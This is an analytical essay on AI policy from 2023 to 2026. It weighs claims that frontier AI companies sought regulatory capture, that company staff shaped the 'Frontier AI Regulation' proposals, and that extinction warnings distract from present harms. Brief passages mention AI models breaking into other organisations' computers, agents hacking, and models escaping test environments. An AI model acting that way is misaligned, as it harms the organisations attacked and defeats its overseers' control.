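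Gurley had made a similar accusation in a September talk in Los Angeles, after getting the audience to shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. According to Mollman, Gurley's evidence included Tropos Networks, a startup his firm had backed. Hundreds of mayors were interested in using its technology to offer free wi-fi in their city centres. Gurley said Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and that similar rules spread to other states. He thought the incumbents in AI were criticizing open source because it was their biggest threat.

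The story about wi-fi shows that incumbents can persuade legislators to protect them, but not that a safety rule would have the same effect. Gurley's suspicion about open source has somewhat better support. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research openly, because AI would become extremely powerful. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. His remarks help to explain why OpenAI kept its own work secret, but they are weaker evidence that it wanted the government to stop others from publishing theirs.

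Several of these critics stood to gain from lighter rules. LeCun's employer released models for free, and Delangue's company hosted such models. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Gurley and Andreessen were venture capitalists, and Mollman observed that such investors might benefit if their startups could challenge the leading companies more easily. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Meta and Microsoft, although Wheeler rejected the licence that Microsoft wanted.

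### The charge returns in 2026

The same accusation became common again in 2026, mainly against Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had already accused people worried about AI of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In August he argued that Amodei's proposals would hold up models for testing and approval while Chinese developers carried on. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it too powerful to centralise.

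A column in Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they comply with many regulations. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation always ends competition. But it is weak evidence about frontier AI, because a frontier AI company costs far more to start than a restaurant, and its regulator is still working out the tests, while health inspectors already know what to check.

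*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei published a call for oversight on 12 September and that Altman agreed within hours. The leading companies also sought an exemption from antitrust law, since an agreement between competitors to slow down might be illegal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The fear of a cartel was easier to understand than in 2023 because, unlike licensing, the plan to slow down required competitors to coordinate.

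Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the word "cartel" the next day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to letting a few Silicon Valley companies write them. One of his precedents came from Europe, where car manufacturers lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition law. They argued that because cars were complicated and safety-critical, manufacturers should control who could sell and service them.

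Another example was the market for credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms that rated bonds, but it never published criteria for recognising others. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez wrote that there were still only three recognised firms 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The precedent applies most directly to a scheme in which AI companies pay a few approved auditors. It is a good reason to publish the criteria and let any competent auditor qualify, but not to forgo audits.

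Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticised. In July it had also signed a letter from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in favour of open-weight models. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that all of AI's biggest companies except Anthropic signed it too. By then Gurley's claim that the incumbents were campaigning against open source was no longer true of most of them.

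Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, had a more complicated interest because he had invested in Anthropic. Late in September he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned against an oligopoly that controlled policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) explains that he was mainly criticising people close to the two companies for funding groups that campaigned for stricter rules; he remained proud of his investment. If regulation entrenched Anthropic, his shares would presumably gain value, so on this point he was arguing against his own interest, although his firm also backs other technology companies.

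Conservatives tended to conclude that the government should do less. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, predicted that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Timothy Noah shared the fear of capture but wanted regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), published in the left-leaning magazine *The New Republic*, he called President Trump a fool for saying that none was needed. He thought the companies' influence was a reason to have somebody other than Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

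On 30 November Amodei suggested more specific measures. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, they included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government might also have authority to block training or releases. Sacks replied with the simplest form of Stigler's argument. He wrote that these were fixed costs that big companies could absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting.

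Sacks's point about model families adds to the 2023 argument. If every model needs its own audit, a company with one large model pays once, while a smaller company that adapts models for a hundred customers might pay a hundred times. A law written for large developers, like the Carnegie Endowment proposal, would avoid this. But safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and alter. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if legislators exempted these models. Otherwise, he is probably right about the cost, and legislators will have to decide whether the added safety is worth having fewer competitors.

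## The objection that AI companies helped write the proposals

Some critics cared more about who had proposed a licence than about who would profit from it. The title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors, eight of them affiliated with an AI company. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI, although Hadfield also listed the University of Toronto and two research institutes. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho worked at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor.

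The companies had a larger share of the leading roles. Barnhart, Leung and O'Keefe were three of the six lead authors. The title page credits only three of the six with writing and research: Leung and O'Keefe, who were both at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. Nobody from Meta or Anthropic was an author. The acknowledgements thank Jeremy Howard for his feedback, but he published his hostile review the same year.

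According to a note under the names, the group was so large that authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. Some authors wrote or edited the text, while others may only have given detailed feedback or joined a workshop on a draft. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge disagreements. For instance, some of them wanted to define frontier AI as any work that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not it might be dangerous. They don't say who wanted this, or who supported licensing. The note is fair to the individual authors, but readers can't check whether the company staff and the independent authors wanted different things.

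### Influence without bad faith

The charge does not depend on any of the 24 authors having lied or been insincere. A senator's aide who wanted a detailed plan for advanced AI in July 2023 had few to choose from, and the first good one tends to become the starting point. People then argue about whether its compute threshold is too high, and someone else has to champion any option the authors did not raise. The professors and think-tank researchers among the authors also made the plan look like the view of a whole field, although two of its main writers worked for OpenAI, which the plan would regulate.

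Sincerity doesn't rule out company influence, because companies choose whom to hire and support. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Nobody has to change their mind, but people whose views suit the companies get more of the salaries, computers and invitations.

Brundage, who co-wrote the July paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, later conceded part of this objection. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was "sure there has been some bias", and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. OpenAI reviewed what its researchers published. Brundage thought some review was reasonable and had helped write the rules for it, but the constraints had become too much for him.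 He did not say that the company had changed anything in *Frontier AI Regulation*, though readers cannot tell from a title page whether a review of this kind removed something.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage still wanted governments to regulate frontier AI, including at OpenAI. That is good evidence that he had believed what he wrote, but it can't show whether OpenAI would have given the same job to someone who believed the opposite.

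### Privately funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. So did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict the companies sooner. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay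 for such placements.

The foundation had financial ties to the companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Until then, a law that helped Anthropic could have made the fellows' main funder richer.

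Lazzaro exaggerated in calling this influence covert, since Open Philanthropy had announced its first 15 fellows by name and its grant record lists the cost of the 2022 group as $2,869,940. Lazzaro also reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times as much, though on all subjects, not just AI. Comparing spending understates what a fellow can do, because a fellow already works in the office and may help prepare the bill, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting.

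Remco Zwetsloot directed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that took over the fellowship. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Horizon took no policy positions, that the fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and that it refused money from donors who wanted a particular policy outcome. Some fellows who had worked for AI companies were quite critical of them. Zwetsloot thought the government could not rely on companies alone to govern the technology and needed experts of its own.

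This is a good answer to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a weaker answer to the worry about selection, because a foundation known for its interest in extreme risks may attract applicants who share that interest. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a grantmaker at the foundation posted examples of its staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies, then corrected the list after two of the critics turned out to be journalists whose publication it had never funded. Another commenter accepted that the foundation was happy to work with its critics, but thought that publicly criticising Moskovitz or his charity might lose somebody a grant.

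Blumenthal's office is the best place to look for an effect, since it had both the former OpenAI employee and a licensing proposal. The framework that he and Hawley announced that September would have required licences for models like GPT-4, which Altman wanted to exempt, and would have let victims sue. These terms count against the claim that OpenAI got its own plan adopted through the fellow, but not against claims of subtler influence, because nobody outside the office knows what the fellow contributed.

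The matter soon became partisan. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter that Biden's executive order would protect established AI companies, and he asked about outside fellows in the agencies carrying it out (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). FedScoop reported that in November of that year he asked the Justice Department whether Anderljung's employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a simpler objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Applied strictly, his rule would keep Open Philanthropy's fellows from working on any AI policy,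 since Open Philanthropy had an interest in the whole subject.

The *Examiner*'s documents from 2026 concern Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money at the time, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. He helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. A company's support for an existing policy is poor evidence that the company caused it. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

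The fellowship continued after the controversy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 and a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

### What policy experts told researchers

Much of this influence is private, so the most useful evidence comes from people who have seen it firsthand. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation, four of them European. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers.

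| Channel of influence | What a company does | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influences which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or releases only what helps it | 9 |
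| Status | Benefits from officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences news coverage, for example by sponsoring it | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as currently important in only four interviews. Agenda-setting is cheaper and harder to notice. A company might hold a workshop for officials on the main risks of AI, or publish its own safety policy early enough for legislators to copy it. Several interviewees had also seen companies push for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends the opposite, so its company co-authors were not simply repeating what others in the industry told officials about the paper's central question.

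Academic capture is the channel closest to the complaint about co-authors. Companies fund university laboratories and own the computers that researchers need to study large models. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, once asked a group of people at a conference who were very critical of corporate influence how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

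Wei and colleagues relied on other people's counts for the scale of lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of the 2023 total. Senior European Commission members held 77 per cent of their registered meetings about AI in 2023 with industry. These figures show who had access, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

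Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared corrosive capture, which would leave weak rules or none. Only three discussed classical capture, the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One thought AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to protect, and the other thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

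Seventeen interviews cannot show how common a view was among experts in general. The researchers did not choose people at random, and found some of them through acquaintances. They approached nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models, so the accused companies had no chance to reply. The list may also have reminded people of channels they would not have mentioned otherwise. A channel that came up in 15 interviews is not necessarily more powerful than one that came up in seven.

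Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had already called for a licensing regime in testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote. Wei and colleagues also thank Anderljung for his feedback. The finding that experts fear weak rules helps people who want strict ones. It shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it would be more convincing from researchers without those ties. The study also dealt only with companies, so it can't settle the argument about Open Philanthropy.

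### Who gives evidence to regulators

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in the public record of comments submitted to US federal agencies. An agency planning a rule usually has to invite comments from the public and consider them. An industry could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only its own experts understand, which scholars call information capture. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments and form letters, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

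Companies cited less than every other group except individuals, and they relied mostly on websites. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as companies, and civil society groups gave 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies.

Tran and colleagues expected AI businesses to favour their own evidence because an earlier study had found that food companies did so in public health consultations. About half of the business comments cited the organisation's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 organisations, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and more of the 38 were civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their own figures contradict this. Self-citations made up 40 per cent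 of the research that universities cited and 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, which made up 64 per cent of their self-citations.

The results make information capture through public comments look unlikely, at least as a general pattern. They are weaker evidence about influence elsewhere, since executives with direct access to legislators have little need to cite research. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They also counted who cited research, not who wrote or funded it. If a civil society group cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, the citation would count as evidence from civil society, even though eight of the paper's authors had company affiliations. The study could therefore miss academic capture even if it were common.

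### Checking the charge against the paper

Tobacco offers a clearer example of how money can affect evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a 2017 study of comments on proposed US tobacco rules, which found that opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had a conflict of interest or had not been peer-reviewed. The tobacco industry's interest was obvious, and doctors could check its claims against patients' health. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the companies' interest is not obvious, because their employees were arguing for rules on their own employers, and the claims could not be checked this way, because the models they worried about did not exist yet. The sensible course is to examine whom each proposal would have helped.

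Many of the proposals would have been unwelcome at a company that wanted to be left alone. Besides fines and market bans, Anderljung and colleagues considered giving a regulator powers to inspect a developer's premises and demand information. They also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, which could slow down the leading developer. A company seeking corrosive capture would hardly have proposed these measures. However, the paper listed options without committing anyone to them, and according to the note on its title page, it did not commit the employers.

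Other parts suited the laboratories, such as the authors' reluctance to require licensing for models already on sale. The authors wanted developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, for example by not releasing its weights too soon. OpenAI could already do that with GPT-4, whereas a company with Meta's strategy would have had to change it. They also expected AI developers, academics and civil society to try out practices that might later become law, and some of their examples came from OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors then have to spend money to catch up.

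The paper's most suspicious feature is that it mentions liability only in a footnote, about developers of narrow models that are dangerous by design. Two months earlier, Hawley had suggested letting injured people sue AI companies. The authors had a reason to prefer prevention, since no payment would make up for a pandemic, but a government can both require licences and allow lawsuits, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in September. Leaving lawsuits out was convenient for every company with an employee among the authors, though it may equally have been an oversight or a matter of space.

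Nobody can know what 24 authors without company ties would have written. Independent experts disagreed about licensing. Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan opposed it, while Matheny supported it and also wanted the government to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size, which went further than the July proposals. The public also favoured approval before release, which 70 per cent of Americans supported in an April 2023 survey cited by Anderljung and colleagues. An independent group might therefore have recommended licensing too, but it would probably have said more about lawsuits and products already on sale.

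### Expertise, disclosure and money

Defenders of the co-authors usually argue that the companies had the expertise, so a plan drawn up without them might have demanded tests that nobody could carry out. This is a strong reason to ask OpenAI's staff how to test a model, but a much weaker reason to ask them whether to enforce the rules through licences, fines or lawsuits. Plenty of lawyers and former regulators understand enforcement better than AI researchers do.

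The companies were also partly responsible for the shortage of outside experts, since a company that keeps its methods secret can then offer its own staff as the only people who understand them. One of Wei's interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such information.

Disclosure helps readers judge a paper's contents. The July title page was better than many, since it named every affiliation and even Shavit's contract. It could also have stated who drafted the licensing section, which authors disagreed with it, and whether any employer had reviewed the text. But these details would not have put lawsuits back on the list. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry's influence. One thought the most important time was before anyone had drafted a law, which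 is when outsiders are least likely to take part.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for research, and more money and expertise for government and civil society. Foundations can supply some of this, but a think tank that gets nearly all its money from one foundation depends on that foundation instead of on industry. Public money would avoid that problem if legislators were willing to spend it. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point in July, when they praised TechCongress, another programme that places technologists with members of Congress, but thought it unlikely to be sufficient. Zwetsloot likewise told the *Chronicle* that fellowships were too small to meet the need, and that the government should have this expertise in-house.

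## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Anderljung and colleagues wrote little about lawsuits or about products already on sale, such as hiring software. Many researchers who studied those products saw the same gap in the wider debate and blamed it on warnings about extinction. They called the warnings a distraction, but meant different things by it. Some thought extreme risks drew limited attention away from present harms. Some thought companies were talking about future catastrophes to avoid liability for what they were already doing. Others thought the warnings might serve as advertising, because they imply that the products are powerful, or might lead officials to listen to the wrong experts.

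A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others. A scientist with no financial interest may still draw attention away from present harms by warning of extinction, and a company may try to use extinction risk as an excuse and fail.

### Limited attention

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) were not constructive, but that serious discussion of actual risks was (quoted in Price and Connelly's 2023 reply, *Nature and the Machines*).

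Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a fair point about individuals, but it applies less well to a committee that has time for only one AI bill, or a newspaper with limited space on its front page.

To prove that extinction warnings distracted from present harms, critics would have to show that those harms got less coverage, money or legislative time than they would have without the warnings. A falling share would not be enough, because public interest in AI grew so much after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 that present harms could get a smaller share of the debate and still receive more attention than before. Researchers later tested the claim with experiments and counts of bills, but in 2023 both sides mostly relied on impressions.

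*AI Safety* (2024) offers some textual evidence from the European Union's AI Act. In the first draft, from April 2021, "safety" nearly always meant the safety of people and often appeared next to health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, the paper argues, legislators were using the word more for the safety of AI systems themselves, and harm to people had arguably become secondary. But the legal duties matter more than how often a word appears. ChatGPT's release between the two dates would also have given legislators a reason to write about general-purpose models even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

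### Avoiding liability

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

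*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Who is held responsible matters for liability, because if the public blames a digital mind, it may forget that a company built and sold the product and can be sued.

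The best evidence for this claim would be a company using extreme risks to escape or delay a rule about its present conduct. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), a study of how companies use the language of safety against binding rules, comes closest to supplying it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that requires stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The companies call their capability tests rigorous, which suggests that voluntary frameworks are enough. But they also call the science of testing "nascent", which suggests that governments should fund more research before they legislate. Each new study then makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

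One of Yew and Judge's examples is Amodei's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large models. He wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also worry about techniques in which one AI system supervises another. When a company presents these techniques as automatic, regulators may overlook the people who label the data, and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for a failure.

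Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are necessarily ineffective. They also record that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because it was important to innovation. Legislators granted the request, exempting open-source systems from the final law apart from high-risk and certain other uses. But Google's argument had nothing to do with extinction. The California example is also a poor fit for the accusation of distraction, because SB 1047 was about extreme risks and Amodei was arguing for a looser law on them, not using them to change the subject. If the public was worse off as a result, that would be corrosive capture, and people who fear extinction would have as much reason to object as anyone.

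Companies can use concern about present harms in the same way. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that the industry had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid strict regulation. After several scandals in 2018, companies moved the discussion towards voluntary principles and technical corrections for bias. Police forces might, for instance, be encouraged to buy "unbiased" facial recognition.

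*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. News articles are an imperfect record of what lobbyists say in private, but these results suggest that companies resisting regulation relied mainly on an old argument that any industry could use.

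### Advertising a dangerous product

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the complaint about hype in an August 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The article listed wrongful arrests, fake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Bender and Hanna thought company research was drawing regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary scenarios. For example, OpenAI had claimed that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but nobody outside could check because the company would not describe the data. Bender and Hanna complained that people who feared a catastrophe then cited such claims as evidence.

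Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote that some sceptics saw the warnings as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic", in a passage quoted in the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023). Bender was still making a similar point in January 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

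Internal marketing plans would be good evidence that extinction warnings are marketing, as would a survey showing that customers or investors chose a company because of its warnings, but Bender and Hanna offered neither. Frightening people is also a risky way to sell something, since it can lead to regulation, lawsuits and nervous shareholders. And an advertisement can be true. If a manufacturer boasts that its car reaches 200 miles an hour, and it does, that is a good reason to have a speed limit.

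Bender and Hanna's objection therefore depended on their view that the products were weak. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and wrote that the models could not reason. By the summer of 2026 that comparison had become hard to defend, because companies were investigating how their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

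### Who counts as an expert

The questions officials ask affect whom they consult. Officials who want to know whether a model could help somebody make a virus will call the company that built it. If they ask why an algorithm refused someone a loan, the applicant and a consumer group may know things the company does not.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of trade unions. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes them calling the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations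 who now seek to shape the rules". As examples of present harms, they cited people being sacked by an algorithm, unfairly profiled for a loan or subjected to discredited methods of predicting crime.

Others had made the same complaint about journalists. In May, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, wrote that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined media coverage of AI's risks (Free Press, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters in March that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

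This claim is the easiest to check, because governments publish guest lists. The British government listed ten companies as participants in a session with political leaders. The signatories called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", so some groups did take part. But a guest list can't show that the subject of extinction caused the imbalance, and a summit on discrimination might also have been full of companies. Senior members of the European Commission held most of their registered meetings about AI in 2023 with industry, and those meetings covered AI in general, not just extreme risks.

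### Remedies that could serve both concerns

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present harms and extreme risks share causes. Developers do not know how to make a system do exactly what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release products before checking them properly. For example, one health-care algorithm was supposed to give the most care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need. Because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan feared that a much more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do far greater damage.

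They proposed independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions and more public funding for research outside industry. They also cited the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud using risk profiles created with AI, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Neither monitoring unusually large training runs nor testing frontier models for help with pathogens would have protected these families. An audit would have protected them only if the law had required the tax authority to undergo one.

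Incident reporting has a similar limit. One office could collect reports of both wrongful arrests and models that escape their test environments, but if the law requires reports only of catastrophes and near misses, the office will never hear about the arrests. Lawsuits can deal with both kinds of harm, but they suit present ones better because someone already harmed, such as a rejected job applicant, can show a court what happened to her. Liability would have to reduce extreme risks in advance, for example by making insurers and directors more cautious.

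Regulators also have limited staff and money, and an inspector who spends a month on biological weapons cannot spend it on software used in hiring. Brauner and Chan admitted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Whether they support each other in practice depends mostly on which systems the law covers, and a high compute threshold leaves out most everyday ones.

Some critics also thought concern about present harms was compatible with concern about future risks. The organisations that wrote to Sunak expected that solving present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, shared a statement against AI harms whose signatories included Gebru and Google DeepMind researchers. Nelson added that a policy group she belonged to wanted urgent attention to both present harms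 and uncertain future hazards.

### Sincere warnings and real dangers

Brauner and Chan pointed out that most signatories of the extinction statement, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Warnings from such people are hard to explain as a plan to sell chatbots or escape a lawsuit.

A group that is independent of companies can still have ties to other interests. The Future of Life Institute received about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, its largest listed donation, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The critics had affiliations too. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which a strict licence would have hurt. More importantly, sincerity does not answer the claim about limited attention, because a sincere warning can take up as much news coverage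 as a cynical one.

Price and Connelly made the more basic reply that a danger may be real no matter who talks about it. They argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for AI. Even an estimated one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would be a thousand times that limit.

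Price and Connelly compared the warnings to those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers feared that cold weather would damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died. But those engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had data on how it behaved. In 2023 nobody had comparable data about an AI system able to kill everyone. Without such data, people have to rely on the judgement of whoever makes the estimate, so it matters whether that person has something to gain. Price and Connelly accepted that motives are relevant where they affect the credibility of advice.

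Their rule also doesn't settle how a government should divide its time between dangers that all exceed the limit. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, distinguished importance from urgency. It argued that a pandemic was still under way, that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change had very likely begun. It added that industry leaders should shut down their data centres if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a good objection to a company that calls the danger imminent and carries on as usual, but it is weaker against someone who expects the danger in 15 years and thinks governments will need that long to prepare.

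### The argument in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Altman, Amodei and Musk then called for slower development, and the old argument over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms resumed.

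Two left-leaning American magazines took opposite sides on the same day, 14 September. In *The Intercept*, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that speculating about what tech executives believed was a waste of time, because their warnings were convenient for them either way. She found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres was growing and people were campaigning to keep AI out of classrooms. But she also mentioned that AI stocks had fallen during the latest warnings, which weakens the claim that the warnings were meant to attract investors.

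In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argued that recent hacking by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had settled the debate over AI risk. He wanted people to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively. His demand for strict rules contradicts the common assumption that anyone who takes extinction risk seriously must be helping AI companies.

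Gebru, who received a Right Livelihood Award that year, remained the best-known critic. In a September interview with *Wired*, a passage of which Dave Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" Her point was that after a collapse people ask who built such a flimsy bridge, not whether the bridge was ethical. She is right about responsibility, but engineers also investigate why a bridge fell so that the next one will stand, and safety researchers say they are doing the same with models. Gebru also mentioned that builders need permits, so her comparison gives some support to the licences that critics of the 2023 frontier agenda had opposed.

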